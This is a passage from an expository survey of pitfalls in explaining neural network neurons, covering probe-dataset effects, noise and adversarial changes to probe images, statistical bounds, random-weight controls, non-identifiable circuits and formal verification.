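In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) used Network Dissection to explain the same ResNet18, which classifies 365 kinds of scene, once with ADE20k as the probe dataset (19,733 images) and once with Pascal (10,103 images). Network Dissection finds the image regions where a neuron is most active and picks the label whose regions overlap with them most.

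With both datasets, 123 neurons had a label that reached the usual minimum overlap of 0.04. For 69 of the 123, the two labels were very different. (The main text gives 60, but the appendix, which lists every neuron, gives 69.)

| Neuron | Label from ADE20k | Overlap | Label from Pascal | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | plant | 0.08 | potted plant | 0.19 |
| 435 | runway | 0.07 | airplane | 0.19 |
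| 239 | pool table | 0.07 | horse | 0.17 |
| 384 | washer | 0.04 | bicycle | 0.20 |
| 257 | tent | 0.04 | bus | 0.28 |

Ramaswamy and colleagues count the first two pairs as similar and the other three as different. Both labels could be correct for a neuron that responds to two unrelated things, but only 7 of the 69 neurons responded strongly to both of their labelled concepts.

A more likely cause is that the datasets contain different things. Dogs appear in 12.0% of Pascal images and 0.5% of ADE20k images. Pascal's bedroom images tend to show a person or an animal on a bed, while ADE20k's show the whole room. A label also cannot be assigned unless the dataset has pictures of that thing, and some assigned labels, such as "tent", barely had the minimum number of pictures.

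The researchers measured how well each dataset suited the network by retraining the network's last layer on the probe images to reproduce the network's own predictions. The retrained layer matched 63.7% of those predictions on Pascal and 75.7% on ADE20k. For a bird classifier probed with images from its own dataset, the figure was 89.3%. The researchers recommend using probe images that resemble the training data.

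Output neurons can be used to test this advice because their correct labels are known. In *CLIP-Dissect*, Oikarinen and Weng (2022) labelled the output neurons of an ImageNet classifier with words from a list of 20,000, then measured how close each word was in meaning to the class name (1 means identical). The average similarity was 0.37 with CIFAR-100 images, 0.39 with Broden (which includes ADE20k and Pascal), and 0.53 with ImageNet images. Adding Broden to the ImageNet images made almost no difference.

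A neuron can also look easy to interpret on every dataset and still get a different label on each. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) found this in a language model in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*. The Quora questions that most activated neuron 221 were about the meaning of songs. The Wikipedia sentences that most activated it began with dates, and those from novels described people taking things out of pockets and bags. The neurons they examined had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns each across four text collections.

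Bolukbasi and colleagues explain that each collection of sentences occupies its own region of the model's activation space, and that nearby sentences tend to be alike. The ten sentences furthest along almost any direction will therefore have something in common. The same could happen in an image classifier that produces similar activations for images of the same digit.

### Noise on the probe images

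Even tiny changes to the same images can alter a neuron's label. In *Corrupting Neuron Explanations of Deep Visual Features*, Srivastava, Oikarinen and Weng (2023) added random noise to the probe images of a VGG16 scene classifier and labelled its neurons again. They used Network Dissection and MILAN, which writes a short description of the images that activate a neuron most. The table gives the percentage of neurons in the last convolutional layer whose label changed. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, and even the strongest noise was hard to see.

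| Standard deviation of the noise | Network Dissection | MILAN |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.8% | 18.4% |
| 0.02 | 6.1% | 28.7% |
| 0.03 | 10.4% | 35.9% |
| 0.05 | 17.6% | 41.8% |

The paper's headline figure, that slight noise changes up to 28% of labels, comes from MILAN at a noise level of 0.02. Some of these changes are small, such as from "plants" to "green grass". With Network Dissection, labels were more stable in earlier layers. At a noise level of 0.05, under 1% of labels changed in a middle layer.

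Deliberate changes had a much larger effect. The researchers changed Network Dissection's label for 96% of the neurons they tested in the VGG16's last convolutional layer by altering fewer than 10% of the probe images, and no pixel by more than 4/255. They could also choose the new label for 49% of neurons. They designed the changes for one neuron at a time, so these rates do not mean that a single altered dataset would relabel the whole layer.

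The network's weights were the same throughout, so a changed label means that the label depends on details of the images that readers are unlikely to ask about. The original label could still be correct, because the neuron may respond differently to grainy pictures.

### Explaining a neuron as learning in reverse

If the probe images are a random sample, an analyst can use statistics to estimate how far a score is likely to be off. Yan and colleagues treat explaining a neuron as roughly the reverse of training a network. A training program searches for a network that matches fixed labels, while an analyst explaining a neuron searches for a label that matches that fixed neuron. Both searches use a limited sample of images, so mathematical bounds developed for training can be adapted to explanations.

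For a single label, Hoeffding's inequality limits how often a measured average will be far from the true one. But an analyst who picks the best of several labels may be picking the luckiest one, so the bound has to hold for all the labels at once. Yan and colleagues ensure this by dividing the permitted chance of failure, δ, by the number of labels, L:

error = √( ln(2L/δ) / 2m )

Here m is the number of images that count towards the score. With ten labels (L = 10) and 95% confidence (δ = 0.05), ln(2L/δ) = ln 400 ≈ 5.99.

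Suppose the probe dataset has 10,000 images, including 1,000 trucks, and a neuron is active on 500 images, 300 of which show trucks. AUROC, also called AUC, compares the neuron's activations on trucks with its activations on other images. Trucks are a tenth of the images, so m for AUROC is 10,000 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 900.

| Score for "truck" | Measured value | m | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.91 | 10,000 | 0.017 |
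| Overlap | 0.25 | 1,200 | 0.050 |
| Share of the class that activates | 0.30 | 1,000 | 0.055 |
| AUROC | 0.64 | 900 | 0.058 |
| Share of active images in the class | 0.60 | 500 | 0.077 |

(The paper's table of formulas defines the last kind of m as a fraction of the dataset, but its derivation shows that it means the number of images.)

So the true share of active images that show trucks is probably between 0.52 and 0.68. The label with the highest measured score can have a true score below the best label's by up to twice the error, or about 0.15 for this share. A label with a measured share of 0.50 could therefore still be the best one.

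Increasing the number of labels from ten to 1,000 raises the error for accuracy only from 0.017 to 0.023. Rare labels have a much larger effect. If a label applies to 10 of the 10,000 images, the error for AUROC is 0.55, which makes the score useless. In simulations with a label that rare, Yan and colleagues found that AUROC and the share of class images that are active were much less reliable than overlap and the share of active images that belong to the class.

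Accuracy has the smallest error in the table but was one of the scores that failed the tests with missing and extra labels, so a small error doesn't make a score good. The bound covers one neuron at a time, so an analyst who labels a whole layer needs a stricter one. It also assumes a cut-off chosen in advance, whereas a cut-off such as "the top 5% of the probe images" depends on the sample.

The most important condition, which Yan and colleagues state on their project page, is that the probe images are independent draws from the true distribution. The bound covers only new images from the same source. A bound calculated on MNIST test images applies to more digits from the same kinds of writers, prepared in the same way, but not to digits photographed on envelopes. In the scene classifier, "horse" could be the right label for neuron 239 on images like Pascal's and "pool table" on images like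 ADE20k's, with a tight bound on each.

### Resampling the probe images

Yan and colleagues also propose reporting a set of possible labels instead of a single one. Their method, Bootstrap Explanation, works with any labelling procedure:

1. Draw images at random from the probe dataset until there are as many as in the original. Put each image back after drawing it, so that some appear several times and others not at all.
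2. Label the neuron using this new set of images.
3. Repeat both steps, for example 100 times, and count how often each label wins.
4. Starting with the most frequent label, add labels to the set until together they account for at least 95 of the 100 runs.

If "3" wins 70 times, "5" 20 times, "8" 7 times and "9" 3 times, the set is 3, 5 and 8. The repetition adds little time because the activations need computing only once. In one test, 100 runs took only about 30% longer than one run.

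The results varied widely between networks. The table gives the average share of runs that produced the most frequent label and, in brackets, the average number of labels needed to cover 90% of runs.

| Network | Network Dissection | CLIP-Dissect |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 79% (2.1) | 67% (3.1) |
| ViT-B/16 | 91% (1.3) | 51% (5.9) |
| ConvNeXt-Base | 28% (7.0) | 54% (5.6) |

The method guarantees that the set probably contains the right label if that label is among the candidates and its true score exceeds every other label's by some margin, which the analyst does not know in practice. When the score is accuracy, with 10,000 images, ten labels and a margin of 0.04, the bound on the chance of a wrong label in a single run is at most 0.7%. With a margin of 0.02, the bound gives no guarantee.

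If the only candidates are the ten CIFAR-10 classes, the neuron that is active on all cats and dogs fails both conditions, because "cat or dog" is not a candidate and "cat" and "dog" tie. Resampling would probably still return both labels, which together are more informative than either alone.

Another problem is that the proof treats the runs as independent, although they all reuse the same images. A misleading probe dataset can therefore make most of the runs wrong together, and resampling cannot add kinds of images that the dataset lacks. The printed formula also seems to contain a mistake, because the guarantee gets weaker as the set covers more runs. With an error rate of 0.7% per run, the guarantee is above 99% for a set that covers 95 of the 100 runs, about 51% for one that covers 99, and zero for one that covers all 100. The set is therefore more useful as a measure of stability than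 as a guarantee.

### Centred digits

The training data can make a neuron look like a class detector even when the probe images are a random sample. The shuffle tests on MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks showed that the training data also affects how neurons group together.

The makers of MNIST shrank each digit to fit a 20×20-pixel box, then placed its centre of gravity at the centre of a 28×28 image. *Cold Case* (2019) reconstructs these steps. The box covers 400 of the 784 pixels, so nearly half of a typical image is blank border. Because every digit is scaled and centred in the same way, the same part of a digit tends to fall in the same place.

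Suppose a neuron responds only to blank paper at the centre of the image. A centred 0 has a hole there, so the neuron is active on almost every 0. If nearly all the other digits have ink at the centre, the neuron will score very well as a "0 neuron" on every measure, even though it doesn't detect any shape. It would also be active on an empty image, and inactive on a 0 shifted sideways so that its stroke crosses the centre.

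In a fully connected network, the weight on a border pixel that is blank in every training image is always multiplied by zero, so training leaves it near its random starting value unless large weights are penalized. If a digit has ink at the edge, these leftover weights add arbitrary amounts to the neuron's sum. An off-centre 0 can therefore change a neuron's activation for reasons unrelated to how the network recognizes 0s.

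MNIST is also easy. Xiao, Rasul and Vollgraf (2017), in *Fashion-MNIST*, compared simple models on both datasets.

| Model | Accuracy on MNIST | Accuracy on Fashion-MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression (no hidden layer) | about 91% | 84% |
| One hidden layer of 10 neurons | about 93% | 85% |
| One hidden layer of 100 neurons | about 97% | 87% |

Logistic regression computes one weighted sum of the pixels for each class, and a neuron in the first hidden layer computes the same kind of sum before the ReLU. Such a neuron can therefore separate one digit from the others fairly well without an earlier step that finds loops or strokes. This makes high selectivity on MNIST weak evidence that the network recognizes a digit by combining its parts.

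MNIST also doesn't require a network to recognize a shape wherever it appears. This ability matters more on MNIST-1D, a set of artificial one-dimensional patterns. A fully connected network reached 68% accuracy on it and a convolutional network 94%, according to *Training of deep residual networks with stochastic MG/OPT* (2021), although both kinds can reach 99% on MNIST. *Scaling Down Deep Learning with MNIST-1D* (2020) attributes the gap to the convolutional network's built-in ability to use nearby values together and to find the same pattern in different positions.

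High accuracy is a further difficulty, because the best models misclassify only what *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) calls "a few pathological test instances". A network with 99% accuracy makes 100 mistakes on the MNIST test set, or about ten per digit. On all the other images, the network's answer is the correct digit, so activations can hardly show whether a neuron follows the answer or the digit. The small number of mistakes also makes it hard to test whether a group of neurons reproduces the network's errors.

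### Blue skies

CIFAR-10 is harder, but its classes often have typical backgrounds. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 1 on images with a lot of blue and 0 on all others. On the test set, it is active on 600 airplanes, 500 ships, 300 birds and 100 other images. Its average activation is 0.6 on airplanes and 0.1 on everything else, which gives a selectivity index of 0.71. Of the ten classes, "airplane" also has the highest overlap with the images that activate the neuron, at 0.32. "Blue background" would be a better label, but CIFAR-10 has no such class. New CIFAR-10 images wouldn't expose the mistake, because their airplanes have similar skies.

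Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, tested how much of a CIFAR-10 image a network needs. They repeatedly removed the pixel that mattered least to the network's confidence in its own prediction, until 5% of the pixels were left (about 51 of 1,024). A ResNet18 classified 95.2% of the full images correctly and 94.8% of the reduced ones. Four people classified 19% of a sample of reduced images correctly, compared with about 94% for people shown full images. Carter and colleagues suggest that people still did better than guessing because of clues such as blue sky, which points to an airplane, a ship or a bird.

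The network's own prediction guided the choice of pixels, so their positions may reveal the class even if their colours do not. Choosing pixels at random avoids this problem. Networks trained and tested on a random 5% of each image's pixels reached 50% to 54% accuracy, about five times the rate of guessing. The colours of these pixels therefore contain a good deal of information about the class, but not enough to explain the network's full accuracy.

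Networks trained on the same images can also rely on different clues. One ResNet18 was only 26% accurate when given the pixels chosen for another ResNet18. An account of the neurons in one CIFAR-10 network may therefore not apply to another with the same design and accuracy.

These results all concern whole networks, so they show that such clues are available but not how many neurons use them. The weight-masking experiment gives a more specific hint, because the network misclassified airplanes as birds and ships without its airplane weights.

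Classifiers also rely on backgrounds in larger images. When Carter and colleagues kept only 10% of the pixels in ImageNet images, networks trained on those pixels reached 71.4% accuracy, compared with 77.5% for a network trained on the full images. The pixels that were enough for a confident prediction were often near the edges, although the object is usually near the centre. For one image of a pizza, these pixels showed mostly the plate and the table. The "bee" tree in ResNet50 similarly includes groups of neurons for petals and green backgrounds. The exact centring and blank borders, however, are peculiar to MNIST and datasets prepared like it.

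### Choosing images to test a label

Ramaswamy and colleagues advise using probe images that resemble the training data, while Bolukbasi and colleagues advise using several datasets. Each suits a different claim. Held-out MNIST images are the right test of whether a neuron is active on MNIST 0s. Testing whether the neuron detects 0s requires images that separate being a 0 from features that usually go with it in MNIST, such as a blank centre.

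Two existing datasets contain handwritten characters that are positioned or sized differently from MNIST's. *Introducing a new high-resolution handwritten digits data set with writer characteristics* (2020) provides digits that have not been centred, scaled or rotated, including a 28×28 version that works with code written for MNIST. Its scans record white paper as 255, the value MNIST uses for ink, so the greys may need inverting. *EMNIST* (2017) uses a blank border of only two pixels, so its characters fill more of the image than MNIST's do.

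For the blue neuron, useful images would show either an airplane on a grey runway or an empty blue sky. CIFAR-10-C adds blur, noise and other damage to the CIFAR-10 test images. It is difficult for the ResNet18, whose accuracy fell to 75% on it, but it is less suitable here because a blurred airplane still has a blue sky behind it.

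## What chance and rival explanations can produce

Even with suitable images and a sensible cut-off, a neuron can match a class by chance. Testing more neurons and classes produces more of these chance matches.

### False links among many tests

Suppose an analyst tests each of 64 neurons against each of the ten CIFAR-10 classes and reports a link whenever the p-value is below 0.05. The p-value is the probability of a difference in activation at least as large as the observed one if the neuron had no link to the class. If none of the 640 possible links is real, the analyst will still report about 32 of them, or 5%. If each neuron's ten tests were independent, about 40% of the neurons would be falsely linked to at least one class.

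*Discovering Concepts in Learned Representations using Statistical Inference and Interactive Visualization* (2022) compares the problem to genetics, where researchers screen many genes for the few that cause a disease. If none of the candidates is real, every discovery is false, even though only 5% of the candidates count as discoveries.

The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides 0.05 by the number of tests. With 640 tests, a link needs a p-value below about 0.00008, and the chance of even one false link stays at or below 5%. This strict threshold can miss real links. The Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which Hod and colleagues used on their clusters, limits the expected share of false links among those reported. The procedure sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and finds the last one no larger than 0.05 × its rank / the number of tests. That result and all those before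 it count as significant.

For example, ten tests might give p-values of 0.001, 0.004, 0.012, 0.018, 0.030, 0.045 and four larger ones. Six are below 0.05. Only two remain significant under Bonferroni, which lowers the threshold to 0.05/10 = 0.005. Four remain significant under Benjamini–Hochberg, because the fourth smallest, 0.018, is below its threshold of 0.05 × 4/10 = 0.020. The fifth, 0.030, is above its threshold of 0.025, and the larger ones also exceed theirs.

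*In Search of Grandmother Cells* (2026), a study of models for tabular data, applies a Bonferroni correction to links between neurons and concepts. One of its tests measures the share of a neuron's total association that belongs to a single concept. With ten concepts and no real links, a given concept has a 0.5⁹, or 0.2%, chance of getting half or more. Among 640 pairs of neurons and concepts, about one would reach that share by chance.

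Labels that the analyst tried and rejected also count as tests. *Labeling Neural Representations with Inverse Recognition* (2023) reports a p-value with each neuron's label, using the 0.05 level, because small overlap scores might be due to chance. That level is too lenient if the label was chosen as the best of thousands. Sen Sarma and colleagues tested their 32 confirmed labels, one per neuron, and 29 were significant at 0.05. Chance alone would produce one or two significant results, so it cannot explain most of these links.

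A link can survive correction for multiple tests and still be weak. On the 10,000 MNIST test images, a difference of only 0.13 standard deviations between a neuron's average activation on 3s and its average on other digits would pass even the Bonferroni correction. Differences that small are easy to find in networks that have learned nothing.

### Number neurons without training

*On Numerosity of Deep Neural Networks* (Zhang and Wu, 2020) re-examined a report that a network trained to recognise objects had spontaneously developed neurons for numbers. The original researchers had shown the network 336 pictures of 1 to 30 dots or shapes in three styles. They counted a neuron as number-selective if its activation varied significantly with the number of objects (p < 0.01) but not with the style or the combination of the two. Of 37,632 neurons, 9.6% qualified.

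Zhang and Wu ran the same analysis on the same architecture with random weights, and 12.8% qualified. As they used more pictures, the share in the trained network fell to about 2% and eventually to zero. They attribute the original result to the small number of pictures.

But luck can explain only part of the result, since a test at the 1% level should let through at most about 1% of neurons that don't respond to number. The untrained neurons probably responded to something that varies with number, such as the arrangement of the dots. With more pictures, even a slight effect of style becomes significant and disqualifies a neuron, which may be why the share fell to zero. The result for random weights is the stronger objection, because it shows that such neurons can arise without the network learning to recognise objects. In a network that Zhang and Wu trained to count, 68.4% of neurons qualified,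 and about 60% still did with 100 pictures per combination of number and style.

### Counting only the excess

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found parts of its brain that seemed to predict the people's emotions, because it did not correct for multiple tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) uses the name "dead salmon" for any case in which a complete analysis finds an explanation in a system known to contain no relevant mechanism. Its proposed control works as follows:

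1. Calculate a score for the trained network, such as the number of neurons with a selectivity index above 0.5.
2. Give the same architecture new random weights, repeat the whole analysis, and calculate the score again.
3. Repeat this for B random networks and calculate

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high) / (B + 1)

Suppose the trained network has 12 class-selective neurons, and 20 random networks have an average of 4 and a maximum of 9. Then p = 1/21, or 0.048. Training seems to have added about eight class-selective neurons, but the test does not show which of the 12 they are.

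With 20 random networks, p cannot be lower than 0.048. Testing 640 links separately with a Bonferroni correction would take 12,799 random networks. Comparing each trained neuron with the *highest-scoring* neuron in each random network is more practical and already accounts for the number of neurons tested.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* compares trained language models with 100 random versions of each. Simple classifiers could use any layer of a trained model to predict whether a film review was positive far better than by guessing, but no layer did significantly better than the random versions. For identifying parts of speech, only the middle layers significantly beat the random versions. The other layers may still contain the information, since much of it is already present in the words and survives random processing.

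A method can also pass a comparison with random networks. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) searched language models for 175 features and found none of them in random versions of two models and 11 in a random version of a third. It used only one random network per model, so p could not be lower than 0.5, but the gap between the trained and random models is wide enough that testing more random networks would probably confirm the difference.

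### Why random weights respond to classes

Images of the same class resemble each other before any network processes them. For a neuron in the first layer of a fully connected network,

average weighted sum on a class = sum over pixels of (weight × average ink at that pixel in the class)

An untrained neuron's average weighted sum differs between two digits unless its random weights happen to cancel the differences between them. Suppose the weights on the central pixels add up to 0.8, and the other pixels contribute −0.4 on both 0s and 1s. The sum is then 0.4 for a typical 1, which has ink in the centre, and −0.4 for a typical 0, which is blank there. After the ReLU, the neuron is active on the 1 and inactive on the 0.

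Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, trained simple classifiers, called probes, on the activations of an untrained convolutional network for MNIST to measure how much class information random layers make available. The probes' error rate fell from 8% to 2% through the random layers, with the largest improvement at the first ReLU. *Image classification and retrieval with random depthwise signed convolutional neural networks* (2018) reached 99.4% accuracy on MNIST with random weights in every layer but the last. For CIFAR-10, it cites earlier results of 53.2% and 74.8% with random weights, and its own random versions of two standard networks did worse. A random-weight control is therefore harder to beat on MNIST than on CIFAR-10.

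Random networks can also produce useful features for CIFAR-10. Amid, Anil and colleagues (2022), in *Learning from Randomly Initialized Neural Network Features*, described each image by 3,072 numbers, each the output of a different random network. A linear classifier did better with these than with the 3,072 original pixel values, for every architecture they tried. Random weighted sums of the pixels, with no further processing, brought no improvement.

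A classifier that combines thousands of random numbers doesn't show that any one neuron stands for a class. *Face detection in untrained deep neural networks* examined single units in AlexNet, counting each position in a channel's map as a separate unit. In 100 random networks, an average of 250 of the 43,264 units in the last convolutional layer responded more strongly to faces than to other images (p < 0.001). Chance would produce at most about 43. *Invariance of object detection in untrained deep neural networks* likewise reports object-selective units in random networks, using nine kinds of object in pictures matched for brightness, contrast, position and size. Such units are very few, but an analyst who searches a whole layer and shows only the best ones will find them.

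Ranadive and colleagues found that selectivity in ResNet-50 rose sharply early in training, so training does add selectivity. They also found that the network's early and late layers represented images similarly at the start of training, so a class difference that random weights produce in the early layers can carry through to later ones.

### Milder controls

Randomising every weight is a drastic comparison. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists several others that test different things, and most of them need no retraining.

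| Control | Question it can answer |
|---|---|
| New random weights throughout | Did training produce the link? |
| New random weights in one block of layers | Does the link depend on what that block learned? |
| Random rotation of a layer's activations | Are single neurons better than arbitrary mixtures of neurons? |
| A partly trained network | Did the link appear early or late in training? |
| Shuffled class labels | Could the link be luck in the choice of images? |

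If a late neuron is still active mainly on trucks after the analyst randomises an earlier block, the link doesn't depend on what that block learned, perhaps because a shortcut connection carries the relevant information past it. Hada and colleagues' decision tree for mixed activations was similar to the rotation control.

Shuffled labels are the weakest of these controls for this purpose. Shuffling spreads images of 0s and 1s evenly over all the labels, so images with the same label no longer resemble each other. The untrained neuron that responds to ink in the centre would easily score above this control.

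The network may still use a neuron that fails the full control. Training may have left a useful random neuron almost unchanged and adjusted other weights to use its output. The descriptive claim would then be true, and the causal one might be too, but it would be wrong to say that the network had *learned* to detect the class with that neuron.

### Four kinds of failure

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes four ways in which an explanation can go wrong. The examples here are for image classifiers.

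| Failure | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Estimation error | The result varies with the images, starting weights or settings, or lacks a correction for multiple tests | A neuron's label changes with a new sample of images |
| Misspecification | Even the best explanation of the permitted kind fits badly | An analyst must give one digit to a neuron that responds to 1s and some 7s |
| Non-identifiability | Several incompatible explanations fit equally well | Two separate groups each preserve every "truck" prediction |
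| Mismatch with the claim | The analyst measures something other than what the claim is about | High selectivity serves as evidence that the network uses a neuron |

Ordinary statistics can handle estimation error, and comparisons with untrained networks reveal many mismatches, such as crediting a network for information that was already in its input. According to the paper, non-identifiability is the deepest problem because better estimates do not resolve it.

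### Every explanation of a tiny network

Méloux and colleagues studied non-identifiability in networks small enough that they could check every candidate explanation. Their main example is a network that computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network has 18 connections and two hidden layers of three neurons each.

One study first searched a network for circuits, meaning parts of the network, with their connections, that produce its behaviour. It ran each candidate circuit with the rest of the network removed and kept those that made no mistakes. Eighteen connections can form 262,144 subsets, and 85 circuits passed this test.

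Next they interpreted each perfect circuit by assigning every neuron a logic gate, such as AND or OR, that matched its activations. The circuits had an average of 536 valid interpretations each, or about 45,500 in total. Many of the alternatives come from the choice of cut-off above which a neuron counts as on. In another XOR network of the same size, one neuron has its highest activation when both inputs are 0 and its lowest when both are 1. With a cut-off of 0.321, it is on only when both inputs are 0, but with a cut-off of −0.003, it is on unless both are 1. Either interpretation can be part of a consistent account of the whole circuit.

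These counts overstate the disagreement. Méloux and colleagues list 24 readings of one circuit in this second network, but some differ only in what a gate would do with a combination of values that never occurs. If we treat two readings as the same when they assign every neuron the same on-off value on each of the four inputs, six remain, which is still too many to establish what each neuron computes.

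The other strategy starts with an algorithm and looks for neurons that carry out its steps. To test a match, researchers copy a neuron's activation from a run on one input into a run on another, and make the corresponding swap in the algorithm. The network and the algorithm should then give the same output every time. In their main example, Méloux and colleagues tried two algorithms and found 159 perfect matches between algorithm steps and groups of neurons, including some for each algorithm.

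Of the 56 formulas for XOR tried in the second network, four fitted perfectly. Two of these, "at least one but not both" and "not (both or neither)", are the same calculation in different words. Location is a bigger problem, because even for a single formula, either of two neurons could fill the same role.

### Larger networks and two digits

Larger networks had more explanations. Méloux and colleagues trained each network on one logic gate and varied the width of the hidden layers from two neurons to five. From the narrowest networks to the widest, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect matches for algorithms rose from 8 to 3,700. No network had only one circuit reading, and fewer than 2% had only one perfect match. The circuit figures are minimums because the search skipped the largest circuits.

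Training a network on several gates at once reduced the number of explanations, up to about four gates, possibly because each task then had fewer spare neurons. Adding noise to the training inputs cut the average number of circuits from 52 to 29, but each circuit had more interpretations, so the total number of interpretations rose. Untrained networks that happened to compute a gate correctly also had several explanations, so a perfect fit is not evidence of learning.

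For a more realistic task, the researchers trained a network to tell handwritten 0s from 1s in MNIST. Its layers had 784, 128, 128, 3, 3, 3 and 1 neurons. They could not enumerate the whole network's circuits, so they examined only the part from the first three-neuron layer to the output, feeding it the values that the earlier layers produced for real images. This part alone had 3,209 valid circuits. Joining any of them to the intact earlier layers gives a circuit for the full network, so it has at least that many.

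This is good evidence that the problem persists with real images, but the experiment covers only two easily distinguished digits and a network with unusually narrow late layers. All 3,209 circuits can also share the same early layers, where most of the image processing happens. The experiment does not show how many different explanations exist for how a network recognises a 3 among ten digits, or a truck in CIFAR-10.

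Studies of language models disagree about how much rival circuits differ. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, extracted 75 circuits for a copying task from five models, using words of different frequencies. The circuits had different connections, but they also worked on the words used to extract the others. In all but the smallest model, a core shared by most of them recovered at least 99% of a circuit's performance. To check that their tests could detect a real difference, the researchers trained small models to use two separate rules, and the tests told them apart. By contrast, *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied seven defensible choices in the analysis and found circuits that were not interchangeable in function.

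### When several parts are each sufficient

Causal tests may not identify a single circuit as the real one when a network has redundant neurons. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a minimal example. Neurons A and B (not those of the digit reader) both copy an input X, which is 0 or 1, and the output is 1 if either neuron is 1, so either neuron is sufficient on its own. Preferring the smallest group doesn't help, because A alone and B alone are equally small and exchanging them leaves the network unchanged.

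A different intervention helps distinguish the accounts by setting X to 0, forcing a neuron to 1, and comparing the network's output with each account's prediction. An account that omits the neuron predicts that forcing it has no effect.

| Intervention, with X = 0 | Network | "Only A" predicts | "Only B" predicts | "A or B" predicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Force A to 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Force B to 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

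Only the explanation "A or B" is right both times, but the experimenter had to know that both neurons were worth testing. In a large network, redundant parts may take over only on certain images, and nobody knows in advance which interventions will reveal them.

In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) looked for redundancy in groups of 12 neurons in language models by testing all 4,096 subsets of each group. One question was about the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. Giving the 12 neurons the activations they had when the model was asked only for the country changed the answer from "Paris" to "France". Across three models, the full group made the wrong answer score higher on a total of 28 questions, while random groups of 12 never did. For 17 of the 28, two subsets with no neurons in common could each produce this effect alone.

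Another of Yavuz's experiments shows that comparing a group with random neurons does not rule out every rival explanation. Setting 12 neurons to zero reduced a model's preference for the correct capital by 27%, while removing random neurons had almost no effect. But replacing the 12 neurons' activations with those from questions about *other* countries barely changed the preference, because the activations were nearly the same on every question. The model needed the signal from these neurons, but there was no sign that it carried information about the particular country. The zeroing result alone could easily have been mistaken for evidence that the neurons store facts about capitals. For a supposed truck group, the equivalent check would be to replace its activations with those from pictures of ships and horses, as well as setting them to zero.

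### One account or several

Méloux and colleagues discuss two responses to this problem. One is to demand stricter criteria until a single account remains. They doubt that simplicity is enough, because it seems arbitrary to reject a completely different explanation just because it has one extra neuron. They prefer to require an account to cover the whole network, justify any omission with causal evidence, and pass several kinds of test. The example with A and B supports this approach, because as long as at least one account fits perfectly, more tests can only reduce the number that do.

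However, criteria that tolerate no error may rule out every explanation simpler than the circuit itself. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) points out that a circuit is always a faithful interpretation of itself, though not a useful one. The paper also argues that interpretations depend on the chosen level of detail and so cannot be unique. For example, "they detect trucks" and "they detect wheels and straight edges, then combine them" could both be true of the same neurons.

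The other response is to accept several accounts and judge each by how well it predicts the network's behaviour and the results of interventions. There is a precedent in physics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics describe the world differently but make the same predictions. The comparison works only while the predictions agree. "Airplane neuron" and "blue-background neuron" may fit CIFAR-10 about equally well, but they predict different responses to an image of empty sky. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* is broadly favourable to judging explanations by their usefulness, but still calls for controls and a measure of uncertainty. It recommends reporting all the accounts if the evidence cannot separate them.

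How much uniqueness matters depends on the claim. If two separate groups of neurons each preserve every "truck" prediction, either group is sufficient, but it is wrong to call either one "*the* truck neurons".

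## Guarantees from formal verification

All the tests described so far use a finite number of images. A circuit can agree with the network on all of those images and still disagree on a nearly identical one. Formal verification uses proofs, and a single proof can cover infinitely many images.

### What a verifier does

A neural network verifier is a program that takes a network, a region of possible inputs and a property that the output should have. For example, the region could be every image that differs from a given image of a 3 by at most 0.01 in any pixel, and the property could be that "3" gets the highest score. The verifier proves that every input in the region satisfies the property, finds an input that violates it (a counterexample), or runs out of time without settling the question.

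Verifiers often start by computing the range of values each activation can take. Suppose *x* can be any number from −1 to 1, and two neurons both compute max(0, *x*). Each activation is between 0 and 1, so a verifier that tracks only these ranges can conclude only that their difference is between −1 and 1. It can do better by considering two cases. If *x* is positive, both activations equal *x*, and otherwise both are zero, so the difference is always zero. But each ReLU that could be either on or off can double the number of cases, and 30 of them can produce more than a billion.

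This is why proofs are mostly limited to small networks. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, still call verification an open problem. They add that many verifiers assume exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers, so results very close to a limit can depend on how the network is run. The competition's winner, α,β-CROWN, combines bounds on activations with case splitting. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* uses the same program to search for circuits.

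### Agreement throughout a region

The first guarantee in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* concerns a circuit that runs with everything outside it fixed, in the experiments at zero. For every image *z* in the region, the circuit has to satisfy

|circuit's score on *z* − network's score on *z*| ≤ δ

The region contains every image that differs from one of a few given images by at most ε in every pixel. The tolerance, δ, is the largest difference in scores that the analyst will accept. In the main experiments, δ applies only to the score for the correct class, not to the other nine.

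A large tolerance can weaken this guarantee. In the four-neuron digit reader, removing neuron B lowers the score for "3" on the example image from 4.0 to 2.0. With a tolerance of 2.0, which the paper uses for both MNIST and CIFAR-10, the circuit without B passes on that image, even though it predicts "5".

Verifiers usually check one network at a time, but this property involves two. The paper therefore combines the network and a copy of the circuit into one larger network that feeds the same image to both. With ten classes, the combined network has 20 outputs, and the verifier checks the difference between the original network's score for the correct class and the circuit's.

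A verifier has to give the network and the circuit the same image to prove the tightest limit on how far their scores can differ. Suppose the network's score varies from 3 to 5 within the region and the circuit's from 2 to 4. From these ranges alone, the scores could differ by as much as 3. If they always rise and fall by the same amount, the real difference is always 1, but the ranges don't show this.

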